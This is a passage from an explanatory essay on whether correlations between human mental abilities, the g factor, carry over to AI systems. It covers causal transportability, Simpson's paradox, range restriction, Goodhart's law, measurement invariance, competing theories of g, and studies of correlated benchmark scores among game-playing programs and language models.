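The formula for the power an animal needs to move also works for tanks, but the correlation between runners' speeds on flat and rough ground does not hold for racing cars. Medical researchers and psychologists have worked out much of the theory of when findings from one group of people apply to another. Two groups of people have far more in common than a person and a machine, so a condition that is hard to meet between human groups will usually be harder to meet between humans and machines.

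### The same causes have to link the two measures

In the one-factor model, two tests with g loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Suppose that in a new class the second test has a loading of zero. Its scores then reflect only what is specific to that test, and the correlation is 0.8 × 0 = 0. The first test still measures g as well as before, so we could not tell from its scores alone that the correlation had disappeared.

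For example, a tan and strong arms might be correlated among farm workers, because long hours in the fields cause both. Among people who use sunbeds, the tan has a different cause, so we can't infer from it how strong their arms are.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, formalized this kind of reasoning. They ask when researchers can use an experiment in one population to work out a treatment's effect in another population that they can only observe. They call an effect transportable if researchers can work it out this way. The method starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Researchers mark each variable if the mechanism that sets its value might differ between the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both.

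One of their examples is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in people under 50 and by 30 points in people 50 and over. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 50, the average effect there is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 points. If only 40% of people in New York are under 50, the average effect there is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 points. As long as age is the only relevant difference between the cities, the effect at each age is the same in both, even though the average differs.

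Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age and found that New Yorkers have more of it. The Los Angeles average carries over unchanged if New Yorkers simply learn earlier in life, but it needs adjusting if they are older. Since nobody recorded age, the data look the same either way. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a finding transfers depends on causes and can't be determined from the statistics alone.

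Some differences between populations are harmless. If New Yorkers are more willing to take the treatment, the result still transfers, because the trial assigned people at random. If the populations differ in something that was measured, such as age, researchers can correct for it by reweighting the results. If people respond differently for reasons nobody measured, researchers usually can't work out the effect in the second population from the trial. And if every mechanism might differ, they have to study the second population from scratch.

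A correlation is harder to transfer than an effect, because no random assignment has removed the differences between people who take a treatment and people who don't. If the healthiest people are the keenest to take a drug in New York but not in another city, treatment and recovery will correlate more strongly in New York even if the drug works no better there. Nearly every mechanism behind a human test score might differ in a machine built from different parts, so anyone who wants to transfer the human correlation has to name a mechanism that humans and the machine share. People often skip this step, and Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

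### Groups and their members can follow opposite patterns

*Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives a simplified version of a well-known case, graduate admissions at Berkeley.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty A | 820 of 900 (91%) | 680 of 700 (97%) |
| Faculty B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |
| Both | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |

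Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in each faculty but at a lower rate overall, because 30% of the women and only 10% of the men applied to the faculty that rejects most applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. In one simulation that Kievit and colleagues cite, it appeared in 1.67% of randomly generated tables.

Correlations can reverse in the same way, as they did when we put the runners and vehicles in one table. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of using a correlation between group averages to draw conclusions about the people in the groups. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart*, a 2014 LessWrong post, gave religion as an example: less religious countries tend to be healthier, but within many rich countries religious people tend to live longer.

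Even among humans, a correlation between intelligence and a brain measure in one age group can have the opposite sign in another. Kievit and colleagues report that Shaw and colleagues studied 307 children aged 7 to 18 and found no overall correlation between g and the thickness of the brain's cortex. But the correlation was negative in early childhood and about 0.3 in late childhood.

The psychologist Peter Molenaar extended the point to single individuals, arguing that differences between people need not match changes within one person over time. For example, people who answer test questions faster than others also tend to be more accurate, but each of them makes more mistakes when hurrying. Molenaar and colleagues summarised simulations of populations in which each person's scores varied over time along two, three or four separate dimensions. A single factor could still fit the differences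 between those people, so a g factor in a population doesn't prove that a single factor varies within each member. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) reported such a mismatch for mental tasks in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*.

According to *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, Molenaar was apparently the first to connect this problem to ergodicity, an idea from physics. Roughly, a collection is ergodic if what is true of the whole is also true of each part over time. Human abilities aren't ergodic, because people learn and age. *Statistics is not measurement* concludes that differences between people give no information about variation within a person.

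*Person, Population, Mechanism* describes an analysis of six samples by Fisher and colleagues, in which fear and avoidance always correlated positively across people. Within individuals the correlation varied much more, and one subgroup had none at all, so the group correlation was a poor guide to how strong the link was in a given person. But only a small share of people had a negative correlation.

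The distinction explains why chess skill can correlate with intelligence even if chess lessons don't raise intelligence. Similarly, even if two abilities correlated across a thousand machines, training one machine in the first ability might not improve it at the second.

### A narrower range gives a weaker correlation

Suppose a university gives all its applicants an entrance test. Put the test scores, x, and the marks the applicants would later get, y, on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two correlate at r, then

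y = r x + e

where e stands for everything else that affects marks and has a variance of 1 − r². The university now admits people by their test scores, which reduces the standard deviation of x from 1 to u. The spread of e stays the same, so the correlation among the admitted students is

r′ = r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²)

If r is 0.6 and the spread is halved (u = 0.5), this gives 0.3 / √0.73, or about 0.35. Admitting only the top quarter roughly halves the spread when scores follow a bell curve. The test now accounts for 12% of the variance in marks instead of 36%. A student who scores one point higher on x can still expect 0.6 more on y, but other influences on marks now make up a larger share of the differences between students.

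This has long misled people about entrance exams. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt complained of the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an exam by how well it ranked the people who had already passed it. Researchers can run the formula backwards to estimate the correlation among all applicants, but they need to know both spreads. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* reports that few of the original studies in its field included them, so later analysts had to extrapolate. Its rule of thumb is to double the correlation if the spread is halved. That works for weak correlations, but it would turn our 0.35 into 0.70 instead of the correct 0.60.

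A wider range raises the correlation. With twice the usual spread, the correlation of 0.6 would rise to 0.83. A sample that mixes complete beginners with experts will therefore produce higher correlations than a sample of experts, even if the same causes operate in both. If a correlation is stronger in one class than in another, it is worth comparing their spreads before looking for a deeper reason.

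The formula also assumes that the same straight line, with the same scatter around it, applies over the whole range. Like the line fitted to the runners, it may not hold outside the range of the sample.

### Why the best at one thing are rarely the best at another

Even without selection, the member of a group that scores highest on one measure usually doesn't score highest on another. For example, the tallest basketball players usually aren't the best, and the tennis players with the fastest serves usually aren't the champions. Extreme traits sometimes have drawbacks, such as clumsiness in very tall people, but the pattern would appear without them.

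*Why the tails come apart* explains this with an imaginary world in which wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Intelligence and wealth would correlate at 0.71. Suppose ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 are 3 above. The most conscientious of the ten should be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3. Adding the two traits gives 5.5 for the first person and 6 for the second, so the richest person probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group.

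A commenter who simulated the effect found that the correlation had to be above about 0.95 for the same member to be more likely than not to rank first on both measures. Correlations between mental tests are much lower.

A top score on one test is still good evidence of being well above average on another that correlates with it. If the correlation is 0.6, the best of a thousand people on one test, at about 3.2 standard deviations above average, should be about 1.9 standard deviations above average on the other. The pattern also has exceptions. Another commenter pointed out that stock market sectors are largely unrelated in ordinary times but tend to crash together.

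### Selecting for a measure weakens it

An employer who hires by test score and a pupil who crams for the test are both using a correlation to get something. According to Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. If true ability and error vary equally, a candidate who scores 4 points above average should be only 2 points above average in ability. This effect, which occurs with every imperfect measure, is also why the best person at one thing may not be the best at another. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it probably the easiest kind to deal with, since anyone who knows the size of the error can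 mark down high scores accordingly.

The extremal variant occurs when selection leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so its readings track wind damage well on ordinary days but badly in a hurricane. This is harder to correct than random error, because the error can't be detected from the ordinary readings.

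In the causal variant, somebody changes the measure, or something that affects it, and breaks the link with the goal. Suppose scores on two school tests correlate partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains all the pupils until they are equally good at taking tests, that skill no longer separates them, and the correlation falls. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar risk in medicine. Once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies will rush to lower cholesterol, and the old prediction may not hold for patients whose cholesterol a new drug has changed.

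The adversarial variant involves other people with aims of their own. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the reward.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which one occurs depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal. Suppose a clerk adds an extra zero to one exam score in a thousand. Choosing a student at random from the top tenth would usually find a strong one, but the single highest score would almost certainly be a typing error.

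Human test norms come mostly from people who did not spend their lives preparing for the test. Developers, however, can train an AI system on one kind of task for as long as they can afford. Manheim and Garrabrant think Goodhart effects matter especially in AI because AI can optimise so strongly.

### The test has to work the same way in both classes

Suppose a school gives a vocabulary test in English to native speakers and to pupils who arrived in the country last year. On a scale where 0 is average general ability, the scores might follow

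native speakers: score = 50 + 10 × ability

new arrivals: score = 30 + 10 × ability

plus some random error in each case. A new arrival with an ability of +1 and a native speaker with an ability of −1 would both be expected to score 40. Anyone who took the scores at face value would judge them equal, although one is well above average and the other well below it.

Psychologists call the fixed number (50 or 30) the intercept. The 10 is the loading, which here is the number of points the score rises for each unit of ability. A test has measurement invariance when it relates to the trait in the same way in both groups. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition from the psychometrician William Meredith, which requires that people with the same level of the trait have the same chance of every possible score, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test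 for invariance in steps, each adding a requirement.

| Level | What has to match | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same tests depend on the same factors | The general structure, but not scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the trait |

The vocabulary test meets the metric level. A gap of 10 points means the same difference in ability in both groups, so a teacher could compare how strongly ability is related to hours of homework, for example, among natives and among new arrivals. The test fails the scalar level, so the teacher can't use it to decide which group is more able. If the loading for new arrivals were 2 instead of 10, the test would fail the metric level too, and a small gap in their scores could correspond to a large gap in ability.

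Even if two tests have the same loadings in two groups, their correlation can differ, because it also depends on how much each group varies in g. If the two tests that correlate at 0.56 are given to a group with half the standard deviation in g, and the loadings and random error stay the same, the correlation drops to 0.24.

Researchers can sometimes compare groups even when some questions on a test work differently in each group. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* cites a simulation in which researchers could draw unbiased conclusions even when this was true of up to 80% of the questions, provided that their model allowed for the differences.

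Sühr and colleagues say that when a test fails, either the test is flawed or the trait itself differs between the groups. They report that a personality test failed in this way with language models. Any such check requires scores from many members of the new class, because one machine's scores aren't enough to tell whether the test works the same way for that class.

### Checking a particular case

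To use a correlation from one class on a member of another:

1. Name what causes the correlation in the original class, and find out whether the new class has the same cause.
2. Check that the original data compare the right things. Differences between members are weak evidence about how one member will change, and averages of groups are weak evidence about members.
3. Compare the spread of scores in the two classes, and see whether the new case falls inside the range that researchers have studied.
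4. Ask whether anyone chose, trained or built the new case to do well on this measure.
5. Look for evidence from many members of the new class that the test has the same loadings there, and the same intercepts if the aim is to compare levels.

Hardly any everyday inference passes all five, but weak evidence can still be useful. Suppose a correlation is 0.6 in the original class, and we think there is a 30% chance that it holds in the new one and a 70% chance that the two measures are unrelated there. If a member of the new class scores 2 standard deviations above its class average on one measure, our best guess for the other is 0.3 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.36 standard deviations above average. If we were sure the correlation held, we would guess 1.2. The estimate of 0.36 can help us decide what to test next, but we would still need to run the test.

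This works only if the correlation is unlikely to be negative in the new class. If −0.6 were as likely as 0.6, our best guess would be 0, and the score wouldn't change the average we expect. Knowing the direction of an effect therefore helps a great deal. Pearl and Bareinboim note that their rules cover the worst case, in which any variable might alter any effect, and that researchers who can assume simpler relationships may transfer more. A doctor might reasonably give a 75-year-old a drug tested only on people under 65 if it acts on something that works the same way at both ages. The doctor would be less sure of the size of the benefit than of its direction, and would watch the patient more closely.

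## Why do human abilities go together, and would a machine's?

Before we use the human correlations to judge a machine, we need to know what causes them. Psychologists agree that people's scores on different mental tests correlate, but they have disagreed for more than a century about why. The scores might all depend on one underlying factor, the tests might draw on overlapping sets of many processes, or the tests might measure abilities that improve each other. A machine could meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

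### One common cause

Spearman thought that people differ in the amount of "mental energy" they bring to every task. Later psychologists proposed causes that are easier to measure, such as processing speed, brain size, or working memory (holding information in mind while using it). van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, accept that these all matter, but point out that psychologists haven't agreed on any of them as the single cause. The candidates also tend to explain little by themselves. According to Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, the condition of the brain's white matter, which carries signals between regions, is a promising candidate but accounts for only 10% of the variance in g.

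van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare this kind of explanation to a set of cheap thermometers. If we read them all in several places, their readings will correlate, because the temperature affects every one of them. If g is like temperature, machines would show the human pattern if they also differed in some quantity that affects every task, such as computing power.

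Finding a g factor doesn't show that such a quantity exists. Kovacs and Conway explain that factor analysis can extract a general factor from any table of correlations that are all positive. This follows from algebra, whatever produced the correlations.

### Many small components

According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), Godfrey Thomson had realised by 1914 that the data didn't require a general cause. He supposed that the mind has many small components, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a random sample of them. Two tests then correlate because they share some bonds.

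Suppose there are 100 bonds, which vary equally and independently from person to person, and a test score is the sum of the bonds that the test uses. Test A uses 64 of them and test B uses 49. Since B's bonds are a random sample, about 64% of them, or 31.4, will also be in A. The correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the square root of the two totals multiplied together:

r = 31.4 / √(64 × 49) = 31.4 / 56 = 0.56

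Two tests with g loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 also correlate at 0.56. The results match because the sum of all 100 bonds behaves exactly like g, although no single bond affects every test. Test A uses 64% of the bonds, so its score correlates with the sum at √0.64 = 0.8. Test B uses 49%, so its score correlates with the sum at √0.49 = 0.7.

*A gaggle of g's* concludes that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and adds that Thomson didn't offer it as a description of how the mind physically works. *Measuring mental capacity* agrees that statistics can't distinguish the two models, but holds that they describe the brain in radically different ways. The difference matters for machines because, if Thomson was right, an engineer who built separate components for each task would remove the correlation between tasks, which would no longer share any components.

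One argument for a real g is that nobody seems able to design mental tests that don't correlate. Noahpinion (2013) describes a dispute in which a blogger used this argument against the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who had argued that g could be a by-product of the correlations. But Thomson's model also makes uncorrelated tests hard to design, since any test that uses a lot of bonds will share some with other tests. Only very narrow tests should be nearly uncorrelated. For example, two tests that each used 5 of the 100 bonds would correlate at about 0.05.

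Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two defenders of g, objected that some very narrow tests have high g loadings, and that tests that seem unrelated can correlate strongly while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. They also argued that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas losing randomly shared bonds should harm every ability somewhat. In their 2017 article, van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the facts behind these objections are all solid. They also think some overlap between tests is inevitable, because it is probably impossible to make a test that measures only one ability.

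Brain damage also poses a problem for Spearman's explanation. Damage can harm someone's spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that this couldn't happen if people used the same general ability for both. Defenders of g can reply that the damage affects only the part of each score that g doesn't explain. That is possible, but the more abilities brain damage can remove separately, the less remains for a general ability to explain.

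### Abilities that help each other grow

The 2006 article by van der Maas and colleagues proposed an explanation with no shared components at all. Suppose we measured the water quality, fish and plants of several lakes, and found that lakes with good scores on one measure had good scores on the rest. We could look for a single "lake energy" behind all the scores, but biologists would point out that clean water helps plants, plants shelter fish, and so on. (Real lakes also contain predators and competitors, so the pattern would be messier.)

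Abilities might support each other in the same way as a child grows up. A better short-term memory helps the child learn better strategies, which make memory more efficient. Language helps with reasoning, and reasoning helps with language. The researchers called this mutualism and described it with an equation from ecology. If xᵢ is the level of ability i, then it grows at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

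The first part describes growth that slows down as the ability approaches its own limit, Kᵢ. The second part is the help it gets from the other abilities, where Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and aᵢ sets the speed of growth. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a small share of every other ability.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, and drew every person's 16 limits independently. With no help between abilities, the correlations were close to zero. When they set every M to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5. We can see why by solving the 16 equations together, which makes each ability proportional to

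Kᵢ + 0.2 × (the sum of all 16 limits)

All 16 abilities contain the same sum, so they correlate at 0.51. The researchers also ran the simulation with abilities that did not help each other but had limits that correlated at 0.5, as they would if the limits all depended on one resource. The results looked almost the same, and one factor fitted both sets of data well.

In the mutualism simulation, two people can have the same high g score for different reasons, one because of an excellent memory and the other because of a gift for language. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, conclude that if mutualism is right, g is only an index, like a share price index, and looking for it in genes or the brain is useless.

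Researchers rarely find that training one ability greatly improves others, but mutualism doesn't necessarily predict that it would. In the simulation, raising a person's limit on one ability by one standard deviation would raise each of the other 15 by only about 0.14 standard deviations. A trial would need roughly 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gain that small. So the failure of chess lessons to improve children's mathematics is only weak evidence against mutualism.

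Young children provide a better test, because abilities that start out unrelated should correlate more as children grow. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that the g factor is stable from age three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong.

A machine would show the pattern for this reason only if learning one task made it better at learning others. That could happen in a network that trains on many tasks at once, but not between AlphaZero's chess and Go networks, which trained separately.

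### Attention as a bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway revised Thomson's idea by naming some of the components. In their process overlap theory, most tests draw on executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, and on processes for a particular kind of material, such as words or shapes. No single process is necessary for every test, but tests need the executive ones more often than the rest.

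*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) gives the theory's formula for the chance of answering a question correctly. Strengths can make up for weaknesses within one kind of process but not between kinds, so the formula multiplies the chances of success for each kind. Suppose Anna has a 90% chance of managing the executive part of a question and Ben has a 50% chance, and both have an 80% chance of managing the verbal or spatial part. Anna will get 72% of each type of question right (0.9 × 0.8), and Ben will get 40% (0.5 × 0.8). Even if Ben always managed the verbal part, he would get only 50% of the verbal questions right.

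The theory explains why damage to one brain area can impair some abilities and spare others, and why working memory predicts g so well. Its main weakness is that its proponents haven't established which executive processes matter or how to measure them. Conway and colleagues admit that the 2016 version treated the executive system as a black box.

Some machines may have a similar bottleneck. A language model that can't follow instructions will fail tests of chess, law and arithmetic, regardless of how much information it has about those subjects. If models differ a lot in how well they follow instructions, their scores on different tests will correlate for that reason alone. Among models that all follow instructions well, this source of correlation would disappear.

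### Health, schooling and genes

Some causes of the pattern have little to do with how the mind works. Scott Alexander lists several in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). Some people go to better schools, eat better as children or breathe in less lead, and some are better at taking tests. Age matters too, since young children and people with dementia do worse at almost everything.

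Genes also contribute to differences in IQ, and Alexander puts their share of the variation among adults at about 70%. The Psychologist reports that genes matter more in adulthood than in childhood, and that the environment siblings share, such as their home, has very little effect by then. But this doesn't help us choose between the theories, because genes could affect one general resource, hundreds of small components, or the separate limits in the mutualism model.

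Small advantages can also grow through other people's reactions. The economist William Dickens gives the example of a child who is slightly better than average at basketball and so gets better coaching, which widens the gap. A child who seems bright may likewise get more help in every subject.

Differences in developers' resources could produce the same effect in AI systems. A company with more money can afford more training data, computing power and staff to fix weaknesses, so its systems may be better at many tasks. Scores on different tasks would then correlate across companies even if no ability inside any system affected another.

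### Do other animals have a g factor?

The pattern doesn't seem to depend on language or schooling, since it also appears in some other animals. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reviews experiments in which mice that did well on one of five learning tasks tended to do well on all of them. One factor accounted for 38 to 43% of the variance, and it also correlated with the mice's working memory. Results were similar for most bird species, but song sparrows needed two factors, perhaps because their scores varied too much from year to year. Other researchers have reported a g factor in dogs and some primates.

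Critics question what these factors measure. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, reports that such a factor usually explains 30 to 60% of the variance in animals' performance, but notes that this share depends on which tasks researchers choose. If every task rewards an animal for linking a signal with food, the tasks may correlate because they all test that one kind of learning. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* adds that people may be more likely than other animals to solve tasks by working out a rule, so similar factors in humans and other animals could have different causes.

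One factor explains about as much of the variance in mice as in people, although mice can't learn algebra or plan a journey.

Correlations between species may not hold within a species, just as correlations between countries may not hold within a country. Alexander argues that chimpanzees beat cows at a wide range of tasks and cows beat frogs, and that this depends mostly on how many neurons each species has. He makes an exception for specialised instincts, such as birds' ability to navigate. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of tamarin monkeys, warns that correlations between primate species might be spurious. For example, a species that is calm around humans might do better on every test that humans give it. The study therefore looked for evidence in differences within one species.

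### How a pigeon flies and why some cars are slow

Researchers who want to know what makes human intelligence general should learn more from comparing humans with chimpanzees than from comparing humans with each other, because correlations among humans don't reveal the importance of traits that all humans share. Similarly, if someone before the age of aeroplanes had tested hundreds of pigeons and found that the fastest ones also made the tightest turns, a "flight quotient" based on these tests might have predicted how well a particular pigeon would do on a new test. But it wouldn't have helped much with building a flying machine, because it wouldn't have explained how any pigeon stays in the air. Every pigeon has wings, so the correlations wouldn't have shown that flight depends on them.

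The flight quotient would still be of some use. If it fell whenever a pigeon lost feathers, we could learn that feathers matter for flight. Differences between people can also give us clues about what intelligence depends on, but only about the parts that vary from person to person.

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) shows how the parts that vary could mislead us. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. An inventor whose car is almost as fast as the slowest of them might think that success is close. But the slow car may just have a broken fuel tank, which someone could repair in an afternoon, while the inventor may be two centuries away from designing a rocket car.

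Grace suggests that many differences between people come from slightly harmful mutations, which keep appearing as natural selection removes them. If so, the cleverest people have fewer faults rather than a better design. She was arguing against the idea that human brains are all so similar that AI must pass quickly from the level of the least able humans to that of the most able.

This could also explain part of the positive manifold, because a mutation that slightly harms all neurons could lower scores on every test. The correlations would then reflect damage that people have in common, and we could learn almost nothing from them about what a working brain does. Grace says that her conclusion depends on how much of the variation in intelligence is due to mutations, which is unclear.

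AI systems usually differ for other reasons than people do. Copies of a model are identical, so mutations don't make one copy do worse than another. Different models vary in design, size and training. If their abilities correlate, those differences are the first place to look for a cause.

### The case for expecting the pattern in machines

Alexander's argument works even if g isn't one thing inside the head, because he treats concepts as "bundles of useful correlations". We can say Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling and gripping things, without needing an essence of strength. The word "stronger" stops being useful when the measures disagree, as they might for Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

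He then compares the correlation between grip strength in a person's two hands (0.76) with the correlation between verbal and mathematics scores (0.72) on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. So mental abilities seem to go together almost as closely as measures of strength. But both sections of the SAT are written exams, and the same schools prepare pupils for both. A typical pair of mental tests correlates at only 0.4 to 0.5.

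For machines, Alexander's evidence is that GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both sections. He thinks this is because larger networks with more training data get better at many things at once, whereas attempts to program understanding by hand have done worse. His explanation at least gives a cause, as any claim of transfer should, but it covers only networks that learn from broad data. A calculator can beat GPT-2 at the sums in the mathematics section, but it can't do any of the verbal section.

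A related argument is that tasks have more in common than they seem to. A machine that can drive a red car can almost certainly drive a blue one, even if someone thinks of these as different skills. An ancient Greek might have seen little connection between steering a ship and forging a sword, because he didn't know that the brain uses some of the same machinery for both. We may be making the same mistake about tasks that look unrelated today, so a machine that is good at one of them could be closer to being good at the others than we would guess.

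People who make this argument accept that it has limits. Nobody needs general intelligence to play noughts and crosses, and a program that could only play Go reached a superhuman level at it. It is hard to tell whether a given pair of tasks is more like the two cars or more like playing noughts and crosses and recognising pictures of cats.

Supporters also expect brain research to reveal more connections between abilities, so they think we should already assume more connections than we have found. I give this less weight than they do, because some discoveries have shown abilities to be less connected than people thought. Early researchers overestimated how much chess had in common with other kinds of thinking, and they learned this only when chess programs started to win.

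### The case against

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong calls g a misleading name because he thinks people solve problems well only in formats that suit human learning. The commenter who wrote that the human correlation need not exist for AIs reasoned that humans have a set of specialised modules that happen to vary together. The comment gives the example of mathematicians, who don't usually use mathematics to handle their relationships.

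Queen, the Princeton system that plays chess and explains its moves, has separate parts for chess and language. Someone could improve either part without improving the other, so across many versions of such a system, chess and language skill could have any correlation.

Other people in the discussion thought Armstrong had underestimated how general humans are. Wei Dai asked why evolution hadn't filled the world with specialised species if specialised minds are so much better. Humans became good at chemical engineering and programming even though no ancestor needed either. Armstrong replied that most animals are specialists, and that a little understanding and planning may achieve a lot. Dai's point still seems strong to me, because if a person's modules can learn programming, they can't be as narrow as a chess network.

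Another commenter suggested, as a compromise, that the general part of the mind might be a module for acquiring skills, which builds more specialised modules. A machine with such a module might do badly at a new task at first and well after practice. A test that allowed no practice could completely fail to detect its generality.

The football-quotient post addressed Alexander's claim about machines by asking whether a language model or a self-driving car is smarter. It concluded that the question has no good answer because the two are too different, but accepted that "intelligence" is useful for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4.

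The question doesn't refute Alexander, since he also declines to rank Einstein against Beethoven. But both men could read, hold a conversation and learn a new game, so they could at least have taken the same tests. A driving system and a language model may have no task in common, which would leave no scores to correlate. Alexander's argument therefore supports transfer between systems that already share a way of learning and a range of tasks.

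Someone who replied to the football post suggested that human abilities might go together because every region of a person's brain uses much the same design of neuron, and that design varies between people. Computing power and efficient software might likewise make the abilities of AI systems go together. If most differences between systems come from these two things, their abilities should correlate even when their designs differ somewhat.

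### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Factor analysis can't show which explanation is right, because several of them predict the same correlations. To find out, researchers would have to alter something and see which scores change. They can rarely do this to people, but they can retrain a network, make it larger or switch off parts of it.

| Possible cause of a correlation among machines | What to change | Result that would support it |
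|---|---|---|
| One shared resource | The size of the network, with the same training data | Scores on all tasks rise and fall together |
| Overlapping components | Switch off some components | Tasks that use those components get worse, and other tasks don't |
| Abilities that help each other | Extra training on one task | Scores on quite different tasks also rise |
| A bottleneck in following instructions | Make the instructions easier to follow | Weak systems improve on every test, and the correlations shrink |
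| Money and data | Compare systems with the same budget and data | The correlations mostly disappear |

More than one of these explanations could be true. In their 2017 article, van der Maas and colleagues combine mutualism, overlapping tests, central processes such as working memory, and help from the environment in a single model of human intelligence. The mixture could be different in machines. If extra training in programming improved a network's mathematics in an experiment, we would have reason to expect the two skills to correlate in similar networks, but we still wouldn't know whether children's abilities correlate for the same reason.

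## Do abilities go together among AI systems?

Researchers can directly measure how abilities correlate among machines by giving many machines the same tests. They did this with programs that play video games and later with language models, and got very different results for the two groups.

### Game-playing programs

*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) examines whether AI systems that do well at some tasks tend to do well at others. It uses the results of a 2015 competition in which 23 programs played 49 video games that were new to them. Each game had five levels, which the paper counts as separate tasks, and each program tried every level five times. The average correlation between these 245 tasks was 0.106, and 42% of the correlations were not positive. A program's success at one game was almost no guide to its success at another, although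 the organisers meant the competition to encourage general methods.

The true average correlation may be somewhat higher. Some tasks were too hard for any of the programs, so Hernández-Orallo added a tiny random number to each result to make it possible to calculate correlations. The correlations for those tasks are due to chance, which pulls the average towards zero.

For a second study, Hernández-Orallo had a computer write 400 short programs at random and ran each of them in 256 simple worlds. Each world was a ring of 21 cells containing 0s and 1s, which changed at every step according to that world's rule. A program could move around the ring and change cells, and it earned more points when it had more 1s around it. The average correlation was 0.125, slightly higher than among the competition entries, although nobody had designed these programs to do anything. Some of them happened to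 write a lot of 1s, which earned them points in nearly every world. When he ran a new version in which half the worlds rewarded 0s instead, and programs could detect their rewards, the correlation fell to 0.004.

Scores on different tasks can correlate because the tasks reward the same simple habit. This may also happen with language model benchmarks, for example if they all require answers in a particular format.

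### Language models

Correlations between tasks are much higher among language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews the early studies. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 34 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They described the scores with three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51. With so few models, the three-factor description didn't fit well by the usual standards.

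Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample in their 2024 journal article, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation was 0.73, and one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Krakauer notes that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

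In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) repeated the analysis with 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, relies on abilities going together for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which turns results on 39 benchmarks into one number per model. That number predicts the individual scores well, which it would not do if abilities were unrelated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance (the first component), then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the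 variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight.

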